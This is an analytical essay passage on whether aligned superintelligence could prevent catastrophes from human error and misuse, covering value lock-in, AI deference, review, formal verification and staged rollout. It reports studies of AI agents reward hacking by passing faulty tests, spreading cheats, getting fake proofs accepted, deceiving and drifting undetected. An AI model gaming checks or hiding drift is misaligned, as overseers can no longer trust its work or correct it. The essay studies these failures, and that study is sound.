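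### Whether an AI's goals can stay fixed

A guard might work every day and still eventually fail if its goals slowly changed. *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years one of the weakest points in the blog's argument about the importance of this century. *AGI and lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defends that idea in more detail. It argues that AGI would make it feasible to store a detailed description of almost any set of values without loss, and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

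The storage part of this argument relies on error correction, which means keeping extra copies of data so that a computer can find and repair damage. In the discussion below the essay, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. A co-author replied with a rough calculation. Each bit, a single 0 or 1, has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on a given day, so without error correction it has only a 0.4% chance of staying correct for a billion years.

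Suppose the computer keeps three copies of every bit and once a day resets all three to whatever the majority holds. An error then survives only if two copies flip on the same day. Any particular bit is almost certainly safe, but a petabyte contains so many bits that about a million would still go wrong. With five copies, three must flip on the same day, and the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving without error. To guard against fires and earthquakes, suppose also that the data is stored at five sites, each with a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data and each restored within a day. There is about a 99.96% chance that the sites never all lose their data on the same day during the billion years. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage, which a civilization could easily provide for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

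Like the guard's figures, these assume that errors are independent. Cosmic rays strike the copies at random, but one mistaken command can change all 25. If an operator with the right password installs a faulty set of goals in every copy, the majority vote will preserve the fault, because error correction keeps data unchanged but doesn't check whether it was right to begin with.

A flipped bit is also easy to recognise because it differs from its copies, whereas a bad decision in a new situation has no correct copy to compare with. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an AI may have to keep learning to pursue its goals, and that learning could change its values if they are spread over many habits and intuitions, as people's seem to be. They propose restarting the AI from its original state whenever an important question arises, describing the situation to several restarted copies in different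 ways, and letting them discuss it. A majority vote among the copies would remove random changes to their values. If some kinds of reasoning tended to shift the AI's values, a cautious institution could forbid them, even if that meant stopping philosophical work.

One critic in the discussion doubted that this would be enough. Suppose a civilization has fixed the goal of creating as much happiness as possible, and an AI discovers a seemingly convincing argument that some method would create twice as much from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a reasoning flaw that every AI in the civilization shares, so they all accept it. The civilization then begins to produce something other than happiness, even though its stated goal hasn't changed. The critic couldn't see how to build a filter to reliably block such arguments. The author broadly agreed that this problem remains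 for any civilization that keeps thinking about its values, but expected a competent one to get most answers right given enough time, precautions and open-mindedness.

The critic also argued that how much potential a method wastes matters more than whether stability is technically possible, because a method that wasted 99% of the universe's potential would hardly be worth using. Banning whole areas of thought could waste potential too. Technological progress often raises philosophical questions, including how to use a new invention safely, so a guard that couldn't consider them might fail to recognise a new danger. Stability also wouldn't help if the original goals were bad. The essay itself warns that a stable institution with poorly chosen values could be an existential catastrophe.

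The case for error correction is strongest for a narrow goal, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons, which an AI could pursue without settling many difficult questions about value. It's much weaker for an AI that follows instructions, because even if its goal of obeying its commanders were perfectly preserved, its conduct would still change with them.

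## The argument that capable AI makes these risks tractable

People cause disasters because they are careless, ignorant, slow or cruel. An aligned superintelligence should be none of these, so it's natural to expect that it could spot a fatal mistake or plot and stop it. That expectation needs four premises. For a given catastrophe that people might cause:

1. Something physically possible would prevent it.
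2. The AI can foresee it, or can respond fast enough once it starts.
3. People have put the AI where it can act, and they let it act.
4. The AI is still aligned when the time comes.

If all four are true, the AI prevents that catastrophe. If they are true of nearly every catastrophe, residual risk becomes small.

Preventing nearly every catastrophe is difficult, because one can happen if even a single premise is false. Suppose each of the four premises holds independently in 99% of cases. The AI then prevents about 96% of catastrophes. This reduces a yearly risk of 1% to about 0.04%, which still leaves a one in three chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. It is therefore easier to argue that AI would make these risks tractable than that it would eliminate them.

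### Yudkowsky on which technology should come first

An early version of the argument was about which dangerous technology people should develop first. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) compared AI with nanotechnology, the engineering of machines on the scale of molecules. He concluded that AI should come first, because success with AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI.

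A "Friendly" AI, in Yudkowsky's sense, benefits people and doesn't harm them. It's closer to a value-aligned AI than to an instruction-following one, because it would refuse some tasks. In nanotechnology, for example, it would develop defences but refuse to develop weapons. Yudkowsky expected such AIs to speed up defensive technology relative to offensive technology, and to take over decisions that people keep getting wrong through bias. A single AI running the Solar System like an operating system would remove the problem, but trustworthy AIs in ordinary jobs would already make the world much calmer.

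Yudkowsky also thought AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but considered this irrelevant. The order can matter even if the two are equally dangerous. Suppose each carries a 30% risk of catastrophe when people develop it without help. Suppose also that an aligned AI would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 10%, but safe nanotechnology would not make AI safer. Humanity then has a 63% chance of surviving both if AI comes first (0.7 × 0.9), and a 49% chance if nanotechnology does (0.7 × 0.7).

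Nanotechnology might make AI more dangerous if it led to much faster computers. Yudkowsky expected extra computing power to make AI easier to build but not easier to align. With enough of it, any good programmer might be able to build an AI, and somebody might eventually create one by accident.

Yudkowsky argues that people who find every existential risk equally unacceptable may choose to face the risks in the wrong order. They might reject a plan with a 20% risk of catastrophe in favour of one with a 5% chance of avoiding all risk and a 95% chance of a 90% risk. The second plan would end in catastrophe about 86% of the time.

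This reasoning supports a choice between technologies but doesn't show that the remaining risk would be small. In the example with two equally dangerous technologies, nanotechnology still has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe after AI has gone well. The physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that aligning an AI removes the danger of the capabilities it gives people.

### Prevention and foresight

Catastrophes caused by human error or misuse look preventable because they begin with something a person does. An asteroid may arrive whatever anyone decides, but an engineer does not have to send the wrong file to the world's power grids. Most of these disasters also take several steps, and stopping any one step may be enough to prevent them. For example, a simple double-check might have prevented the failure at Knight Capital.

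But a catastrophe that is easy to prevent may be impossible to stop once it has begun. Yudkowsky observed that offensive technology had far surpassed defensive technology in the twentieth century, and that no shield could withstand a direct hit from a nuclear weapon. He wrote that it "could go either way" whether attack would still beat defence at the limits of technology. If it does, the AI has to stop every attacker before they strike, which makes the other premises much harder to satisfy.

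A world in which defence always wins has a different problem, because outsiders cannot stop abuses inside a defended community. Yudkowsky imagined rulers who create and torture trillions of conscious beings behind impenetrable defences. An AI would have to prevent such rulers from gaining control.

If people gave it access, a superintelligence could read every change to a power grid's software and every order for laboratory equipment, which could often be enough to spot trouble early.

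Predicting further ahead is much harder, even for a superintelligence. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) bases this claim on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Detailed weather forecasts, for instance, become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days.

Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown about 244 million times (5^12), from the size of an atom to the size of the disks. Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces, because 5^4 is 625. A superintelligence would face the same limit, since some uncertainty at the scale of atoms is unavoidable.

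Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour inherently unpredictable too. If so, a superintelligence might be unable to tell which of a million biologists will decide to release a virus ten years from now.

An aligned superintelligence may not need to predict human error and misuse to prevent them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter replied that people would ask an aligned AI for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argued that the more control you have over outcomes, the less you need accurate long-range forecasts. For example, an AI that screened every DNA order for dangerous sequences could stop a murderous biologist without predicting who it would be. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system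 are often predictable even when individual events are not, so the AI might still be able to estimate roughly how many attempts to expect.

I think the replies answer the general objection from chaos, but they depend on the AI having control. It can avoid having to predict the biologist's behaviour only if somebody has let it screen the orders.

### Permission and lasting alignment

There are good reasons to expect people to give a superintelligence a lot of authority. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* predicts that avoiding deference to AIs will become less and less competitive as they improve. A company that has people check every decision will presumably lose to one that doesn't. Redwood uses "full deference" to mean that AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage outside risks and make strategic decisions.

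In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI. An AI could be more virtuous than people, because developers design it with moral aims, whereas evolution shaped people without regard to morality. It could also be far more intelligent, and fast enough to deal with threats that develop faster than any human can decide.

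Bentham's Bulldog would first require strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, and would want it to have stable preferences, philosophical ability and a good record on smaller decisions, such as running a company. People would have to manage the risks mostly on their own while they gathered this evidence.

The main difficulty is that the people who most need stopping have the least reason to let an AI stop them. A president who plans to cancel an election won't authorise an AI to prevent it. Even well-meaning people might ignore the AI's advice. Bentham's Bulldog expects most people to disbelieve or disregard moral conclusions that conflict with their own, and treats this as a reason to let AIs decide rather than just advise. But people who won't take an AI's advice seem unlikely to give it the power to decide.

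Keeping an AI aligned may be easier than persuading people to trust it. Finnveden and colleagues proposed restarting an AI from its original state. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also relies on exact copies, arguing that a regime could keep replacing its AI workers with fresh copies of one perfectly loyal model. A better government could use the same method to keep a better AI aligned.

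Without such resets, hidden changes could build up. A post on Redwood Research's blog warns that developers who repeatedly correct AIs that have drifted out of alignment will be left with the ones whose drift they can't detect. Suppose a government runs 10,000 AI guards, 1% of them drift each month, and developers catch 99 of every 100. They miss one guard each month, and if the missed guards stay hidden, about 120 will be misaligned after ten years.

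Replacing all 10,000 guards from the original snapshot would remove these too, but it would also erase everything the guards had learned. An old snapshot also doesn't help when new dangers require a more capable model. Bentham's Bulldog would object to permanent resets for another reason: AIs that reason well about morality should sometimes change their values. People would have to decide which changes are drift and which are progress, and they might get it wrong.

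### What can wait for a superintelligence

If an aligned superintelligence could solve the remaining problems, there might be little point in working on them now. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this view "all or nothing". It holds that nothing else matters if alignment fails, and that AI will solve the other problems if alignment succeeds. They reject this view because they expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, with some problems arriving or becoming impossible to solve before a superintelligence can help.

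MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many things should wait. If AI will soon be much better at discovering drugs, starting a drug search today helps only until that AI arrives. They also expect nanotechnology to come late, so they see limited value in preparing for it now, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in it. This fits Yudkowsky's preferred order, in which a Friendly AI already exists to help when nanotechnology arrives.

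Seizures of power are different because a group of people could take over a country or an AI company early, using systems well short of superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could happen sooner than a takeover by AI, since the AI would have willing help from people who already hold some power. A superintelligence built afterwards couldn't undo the seizure, because the people who had seized power would control it. AI might similarly damage public debate before anyone can use it to repair the damage.

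Sometimes people can delay the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without broad approval. That would give people time to ask a superintelligence how to govern space before anyone claims it.

In other cases, the opportunity to solve a problem comes before the problem does. Governments are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, which could influence how many drones they build later. They may also reach major agreements on outer space around 2027. The last significant space treaty has lasted nearly 60 years with little change.

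Institutions are slow too. Treaties can take years to negotiate, officials need time to learn about a subject, and political terms usually last for years. The people in power when superintelligence arrives may therefore have taken office long before. Some would use it to cooperate and others to dominate, and they will be hard to replace during the transition.

An agreement may also depend on nobody knowing who will win. Suppose the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, and one of them has a 20% chance of winning everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this country should prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources. For example, if the value of resources grows with their square root, so that each additional unit matters less, the guaranteed fifth is worth 0.45 of the maximum and the gamble only 0.2. The country with the 80% chance also gains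 from a deal, since a guaranteed four fifths is worth 0.89 and its gamble 0.8. But once one country has won, it has no selfish reason to share. The same applies within a country, where almost everyone might support limits on power until they learn who stands to gain it.

This part of their analysis is the most important for misuse by people in charge. If an instruction-following superintelligence will obey whoever controls it, limits on those people have to be in place before they gain control. Some honest errors also have to be prevented in advance, because nobody can ask an aligned superintelligence to check the first deployment of one.

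MacAskill and Moorhouse add that work done now could affect how much AI eventually helps people. Researchers could collect data that makes AI useful for a particular problem a few months earlier, which might matter a lot during such rapid change. Governments could remove rules that stop officials from using the best models, and officials could get used to taking AI's advice. Getting used to AI's advice may be difficult, because officials today often choose advisers for their loyalty or ideology even when better experts are available.

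Developers could also decide in advance whether an AI will help a politician gain power, refuse, or flatter the politician's existing opinions. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, a later list from the research organisation Forethought, puts independent testing of such character traits first. Access also matters, because if only a few leaders have superintelligent advice, other people may struggle to hold them to account. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour wide access to this advice, except on subjects like how to design a bioweapon.

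*Which questions can't we punt* applies similar reasoning to strategy research. It recommends focusing on decisions people must make before AI gives them about 100 times as much research capacity, which it guesses could take around five years. It leaves questions about governing galaxies mostly for later, but allows some early work on them in case the expected AI help doesn't come.

A commenter thought this underestimated the uncertainty. If there is a 50% chance that AI will later do the same research far better, work done today loses about half its expected value. At 90% it loses about nine tenths, but the commenter thought people could rarely be that confident. AI might be good at engineering long before it is good at philosophy, or outsiders might not have access to the best systems. One of the essay's authors replied that a technological boom could easily justify such confidence, much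 as people before the industrial revolution could have expected that others would think far more about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon.

Another commenter pointed out that strategy is almost entirely intellectual work, while other preparations, such as systems to detect and resist new diseases, need time for physical construction. An AI may design a better air filter in an afternoon, but someone still has to manufacture it and install it in millions of buildings.

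### Problems that remain after alignment

Even people who think alignment is going well expect serious problems afterwards. AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) that models already mostly try to do what their developers intend, and that each aligned model can help align the next. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* disputes such optimism, citing experiments in which models blackmailed, deceived and cheated. But Garriga-Alonso's list of remaining problems is useful even if the optimism is wrong.

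Garriga-Alonso's list of problems includes bioterrorism, someone becoming "God-Emperor Forever", animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds, economic incentives that destroy what people value, and the loss of meaningful work. Garriga-Alonso leaves out poverty and disease because AI-driven growth should solve them if power is distributed well, and if it isn't, the poor and sick will be in trouble anyway.

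Garriga-Alonso is fairly relaxed about hacking, because better programming languages and stronger isolation between programs could already remove many of the flaws that hackers exploit. Garriga-Alonso worries more about biology and recommends investing in faster defences against disease, but in 2025 thought language models didn't yet help bioterrorists much.

One reader replied that most of the problems on the list would solve themselves. The reader argued that if developers can make an AI want whatever a person or group wants, the AI can work out what they would want after careful reflection, leaving only the question of whose wishes count. Garriga-Alonso disagreed, partly because an AI that helped every user without restriction would also help those who want to kill. The reader's argument works best when the AI is aligned with everyone affected.

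A more pessimistic argument about solving these problems beforehand, published in 2026, was that ordinary research wouldn't settle them within a decade. It covered eight problems, including misuse, malevolent leaders, mass unemployment and moral error. People have made very little progress on similar philosophical questions in 300 years, and getting just one of the eight wrong could be catastrophic. If research had a 70% chance of solving each problem, independently, it would have less than a 6% chance of solving all eight.

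The essay considered four alternatives: looking for research that helps with every problem at once, pausing AI development, using human-level AI to work on the problems before building anything more powerful, or designing a superintelligence that is likely to solve them itself. Its author preferred a pause but doubted that people could achieve one. A commenter objected that human-level AI should also be able to solve any problem humans can solve. That seems right for finding answers, but the essay also noted that solving a moral problem doesn't make people act on the solution. It claimed that most moral philosophers agree factory farming is wrong, yet the practice continues.

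The 2026 argument is therefore a better reason to seek AI's help than to expect AI to succeed. Slow progress by human researchers makes superintelligent help more valuable, but it doesn't show that a solution exists or that people would adopt it.

### Whether intelligence guarantees a solution

Being much smarter than us doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence would find a way to prevent human error and misuse, because intelligence can only find solutions that exist. A chess player who has no legal move that prevents checkmate on the next move will lose, however good they are. Heninger and Johnson similarly argue that greater intelligence adds little to prediction when the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that nobody could do it well.

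People are often wrong about which problems have no solution. Yudkowsky thought humanity might be missing obvious answers to many of its problems, and a much better thinker would probably find some of them. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that an AI could outsmart humanity despite the limits on what it can predict. That argument is a warning about takeover, but an aligned AI could use the same advantage to help people. The case for tractability is therefore fairly strong when only a good idea is missing, as with a hidden software bug, but weaker when the AI also needs information, time or cooperation.

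Some information may be unavailable to any intelligence. Suppose two conspirators meet in person to share a long random key, then encrypt their messages with a one-time pad, using each part of the key only once. To anyone without the key, an intercepted message could equally well be any text of the same length, so even a superintelligence couldn't decode it. The AI might still catch the conspirators, but only if it had access to other evidence, such as records of their purchases or footage from a camera in the room.

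A solution can arrive too late even if an AI finds it immediately. For example, an engineered virus might have infected 1,000 people, with infections doubling every four days. A vaccine might take 30 days to design and another 60 to test, manufacture and distribute. If nothing else slowed the virus, it would infect most of the world within those 90 days. An AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would save a month, but about 33 million people would still be infected by day 60. If people had also prepared factories and emergency testing rules that cut the 60 days to 20, about 32,000 people would be infected by day 20, when the vaccine was ready.

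Procedures can also cause such delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that in 2020 the US medicines regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator had to give at least 15 days' public notice. In the imagined outbreak, a month's wait would multiply infections more than a hundredfold.

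An AI that finds a solution in time may still have to persuade people to use it, and there is some evidence that AI can change minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. They also warn that people who know how persuasive AI can be may become more stubborn and reject good advice along with bad. Someone intent on misuse, such as a president who wants to cancel an election, can also refuse to listen.

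## Checking, proving and undoing as remedies for honest error

Honest error should be easier to prevent than misuse, because the person making the mistake would be glad to be stopped. An aligned superintelligence could review a change before its release, prove that a program does what its specification requires, or help undo a release that has gone wrong. How much these remedies help depends on whether they fail independently or together.

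### Checking

Unlike a busy human reviewer, a superintelligence could read the whole program, every setting, the release plan and the state of each machine, and predict what the release would do. It might warn the grid engineer who picked the wrong file that 300 substations will stop reporting within a minute. It could also test the file on a simulated national grid, under overloads that have never occurred on a real one.

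Much of this checking doesn't require great intelligence. Comparing the chosen file with the plan, or counting the servers that received it, would catch many wrong releases. But a review also depends on what the reviewer knows. If a firm's inventory omits a substation that still runs software from 1998, the AI may correctly predict a release's effect everywhere except there.

A firm would probably use many copies of one model as reviewers, since copies are cheap. But the copies would share the same training, so they might all overlook the same faults. Suppose a single reviewer misses 1% of faulty releases. Half of these misses are random lapses, and the other half come from a blind spot that every copy shares. Two copies together then miss about 0.5%, because the second catches nearly all of the first one's lapses. Another 298 copies would barely lower that figure, but adding one much weaker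 reviewer that missed a fifth of faulty releases, for unrelated reasons, would cut it to 0.1%.

How often copies fail together has to be measured, and the evidence so far comes from present models. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act with little supervision. The agents ran on six leading models, and Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

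Each agent in these experiments received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code that treated test inputs specially, and told them to write "ABORT" and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by recognising the test's input and returning the wrong answer it expected.

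Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, labelled as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated as well, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If three agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, all three would cheat in about one case in 3,000. If the first agent's cheats were always accepted and the other two always saw them, all three would cheat in roughly one case in 16.

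Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent that always cheated, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of the agents cheated on a second problem.

Another of Vaid's experiments added an AI reviewer that accepted or rejected each submission. The reviewer was the same model as the workers, yet it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A model can therefore recognise a fault in review that it would commit when working. But the cheats left visible traces in the code, and a subtle honest mistake might not. Vaid didn't test whether several reviewers overlook the same subtle mistakes.

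Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading either. Of the 172 workers, 59 cheated after seeing a cheat in the file, even though it was nearly always labeled "rejected".

Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it encountered an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

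An aligned superintelligence presumably wouldn't cheat when reviewing a release, but it might reasonably treat another reviewer's approval as evidence that the release is safe. One mistaken approval could then lead to many others. Reviewers should therefore reach their verdicts before seeing anyone else's.

Starting each review with a fresh copy may help too. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

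Warnings worked best before anyone had accepted the work. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if an earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was labelled "accepted". A firm would therefore make better use of its reviewers by collecting their objections before it releases software.

### Proving

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a written specification, with a computer checking every step of the proof. For example, the specification for a program that sets how far a dam's gates open might require it to handle impossible requests such as 140% or −20%.

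- Specification: for every whole number x, gate(x) is between 0 and 100. If x is already between 0 and 100, gate(x) equals x.
- Program: if x is below 0, return 0. If x is above 100, return 100. Otherwise return x.
- Proof: every whole number is below 0, above 100, or between the two. In the first case the result is 0 and in the second it is 100, and both are within the limits. In the third case the result is x itself, as the specification requires.

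Testing might cover a few thousand requests, while the proof covers all of them. But the proof only shows that the program meets its specification. If the specification had contained only its first sentence, a program that always opened the gates to 50% would have met it. Even the full version doesn't mention dates, so if the operator types Tuesday instead of Thursday, the proved program will follow the specification and open the gates to 100% above a crowded campsite.

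AI has already proved much larger programs correct. A general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used data-compression library, and proved the new version correct, according to slides from Lean (2026), the project behind a language for writing programs and checking proofs. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes a similar Lean project that took the developer Kim Morrison and Anthropic's Claude Code about two months and 660 sessions. Its main theorem guarantees that any data smaller than about a gigabyte is exactly the same after being compressed and decompressed.

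That is a useful guarantee, but the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so a pair of programs that left the data unchanged would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover what happens when someone tries to decompress a damaged or malicious file that the compressor never produced.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports 105 million test runs of such a verified library. The tester found no memory errors in the application code, but found two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover. One was a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The other was in an unverified part of the program and let an attacker make the program unusable.

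The best-known verified program is probably seL4, an operating-system kernel. According to seL4's own site, the kernel's proofs extend from a high-level specification down to the binary code that the processor executes. They rule out whole classes of common faults, including the kind of memory error that crashed the computers of CrowdStrike's customers. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, explains that users don't have to trust the compiler, which turns source code into binary, because an automatic tool verifies the compiler's output.

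The proofs still assume that the hardware works, that the startup code and some handwritten low-level code are correct, and that devices that access memory without going through the processor behave correctly. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* warns that a faulty chip, or a cosmic ray that changes a value in memory, can make the proof's predictions wrong. The project also acknowledges that users may expect things of the kernel that nobody has proved. For example, even a kernel with no errors will run a faulty grid program.

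Proofs this thorough used to take too much work for most software, but AI is changing that. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean code.

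This work exposed errors in the published mathematics. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a claim in Walter's 1986 proof fails for one group, PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the mathematicians Lyons and Solomon to prove a new theorem that filled the gap.

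Experts had relied on the flawed argument for 40 years. A proof checker checks every step, so it is a useful complement to human and AI reviewers, who can lose focus or approve a page without reading it. At one line a second, a person would need 16 months without sleep to read Axiom's code. But people only have to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, because the checker checks the rest.

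Axiom also had an advantage that most software developers lack, because mathematicians already agreed on what the theorem meant. People don't agree on everything a power grid's software should do in a storm, or on which district should lose power first. Nobody has a specification of "aligned" precise enough to prove that a particular AI model meets it.

A proof checker can be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and the proof checker Lean accepted it because of a bug. Developers issued a fix an hour after receiving a report, according to a post-mortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

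Independent checkers offer some protection. Programmers have written versions of Lean's checker in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. In Kumar's case, according to Lean's release notes, a separate checker called nanoda didn't have the same bug, but it had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. Honest errors would rarely hit two unrelated bugs at once, but someone trying to fool the checkers could do it deliberately, as could an AI trained too hard to get its proofs accepted.

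A more ordinary danger is that the AI proves the wrong thing. Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that an AI may rewrite a problem into an easier one without showing that the two are the same. After OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found a related fault. The computer-checked proof did not match the one in the accompanying paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). Hansen thinks the checked proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

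In software, the same mismatch can occur when people prove one program correct and release another. A proof about version 12 doesn't cover version 21, which the operator might install by mistake. One remedy that takes little computation is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Operators could set machines to run only files whose fingerprints are on an approved list. This would work even for an AI model that nobody can formally verify, because the check only has to confirm that the file is the one people approved. But someone still has to put the right fingerprint on the list and remove those of old versions that are no longer safe.

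### Undoing

If a faulty version gets past the reviewers and proofs, a firm can still limit the damage by releasing it in stages. It might update 100 machines and watch them, then update 10,000, then the rest. The first stage is useful only if the fault appears there. Suppose a faulty version gives each machine a one in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. A firm that watches 100 machines for one day has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure. To have a 95% chance, it must watch them for 30 days, or 3,000 machines for one day. If it instead updates 10 million machines at once, about 10,000 will fail on the first day.

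Some faults won't appear in the early stages however long the firm waits. A program might fail only on a certain date, or only when a heatwave overloads the national grid. Such a program could pass every stage and then fail on all the machines at once. An aligned superintelligence could reduce this danger by working out which rare conditions matter and creating them artificially on the first few machines.

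Staging also delays good updates, including urgent ones like CrowdStrike's detection rules. The firm has to weigh that delay against the risk of a faulty update, and better predictions from the AI would help it choose.

Automatic reversal makes staging faster and safer. The system compares updated machines with those not yet updated, and restores the old version if the updated ones do noticeably worse. The part that triggers a reversal has to keep working when the new version fails. For example, a device can keep the previous version in separate storage, with a small independent program that starts it whenever the new version doesn't report that it is working.

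However, reversal conflicts with the approved list of fingerprints. The list should exclude old versions so that nobody installs one by mistake, but reversal requires an old version that the machines will accept. A reasonable compromise is to keep only one old version on the list, the last one known to be safe.

Restoring the old file also doesn't reverse everything the new one did. The new file may have sent orders, overwritten records or influenced other systems. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents read in a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat and penalised the teammate. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so most agents still copied the cheat after the reversal.

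Detecting an error does little good without the power to stop it. tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a swarm of AI agents worked on mathematical problems and one found a way to get fake proofs accepted. The swarm had genuinely solved 37 problems before the trick spread through a shared library and helped clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the fakes, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop it. An aligned superintelligence that could only send alerts would also lack the tools to stop the errors it detected.

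When an act can't be undone, people have to catch the mistake beforehand. One remedy is a compulsory delay between an order and its execution. If people notice half of all mistaken orders within a day, and half of the remaining ones on each day after that, a week's delay lets fewer than one in 100 through. The delay helps only if somebody uses the time to recheck the order, and it isn't an option when waiting is dangerous, as when a dam is about to overflow.

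Independent backups protect data and programs that an error might destroy. They should be kept in different places, on different kinds of equipment and under different passwords, so that one mistaken command can't reach them all. They also have to go back to before the error began. If a firm keeps copies for 90 days but takes six months to notice that an update has been corrupting its records, every copy will contain corrupted records.

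None of this helps if the harm is over before anyone detects it. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so a system that took five minutes to notice and stop the fault would still have let it lose about $50 million. A superintelligence might react within a second, but a single transmission can do some kinds of harm before then.

Suppose a company has two versions of an AI model for biology, one that refuses to help design viruses and one that doesn't. An employee means to publish the first but uploads the second, and strangers copy it within minutes. The company can delete its own file immediately, but not the copies. Releasing the model to a few people first wouldn't help much either, since one careless or malicious recipient could pass it on to everyone else.

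Living things can be just as hard to recall. If scientists release mosquitoes carrying a genetic change designed to spread through wild populations, and the change has an unexpected effect, they may be unable to restore the original population. A trial on a remote island would be a kind of staged release, but the change could spread beyond the island if a mosquito escaped on a ship.

### Mistakes that pass all three remedies

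Checking, proving and undoing should handle most mistakes in carrying out a sound plan. The AI can check an operator's actions against the plan for errors such as picking the wrong file, missing a server or swapping two digits, and it can check a programmer's code against the specification. If a mistake still gets through, staging and reversal will usually limit the damage. An aligned superintelligence could make such accidents very rare in any organisation that let it do this work.

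Mistakes in the plan itself are much harder to catch. If engineers wrongly decide that every substation should disconnect at 80% of its rated load, a reviewer may find that the code matches their decision, and a proof may confirm the match. The monitoring system may even count the disconnections as successes. All three remedies then fail because each depends on comparing the system with the engineers' mistaken decision.

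Suppose review misses one dangerous mistake in 100, proof misses one in ten of those, and reversal fails for one in ten of those that remain. If these failures are independent, one mistake in 10,000 causes lasting harm. But if one mistake in 200 is in the plan itself, and all three remedies rely on the plan being correct, about one in 200 causes lasting harm, roughly fifty times as many. Better proofs or faster reversal would hardly reduce that number.

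A superintelligence could also question the plan. It could tell the engineers that their rule would black out three cities on a hot afternoon and ask whether they meant that. This should expose most plans that rest on a false belief about the world, if the engineers listen. It would help less when the engineers understand the consequences but misjudge how bad they are, or when nobody, including the AI, has seen the danger.

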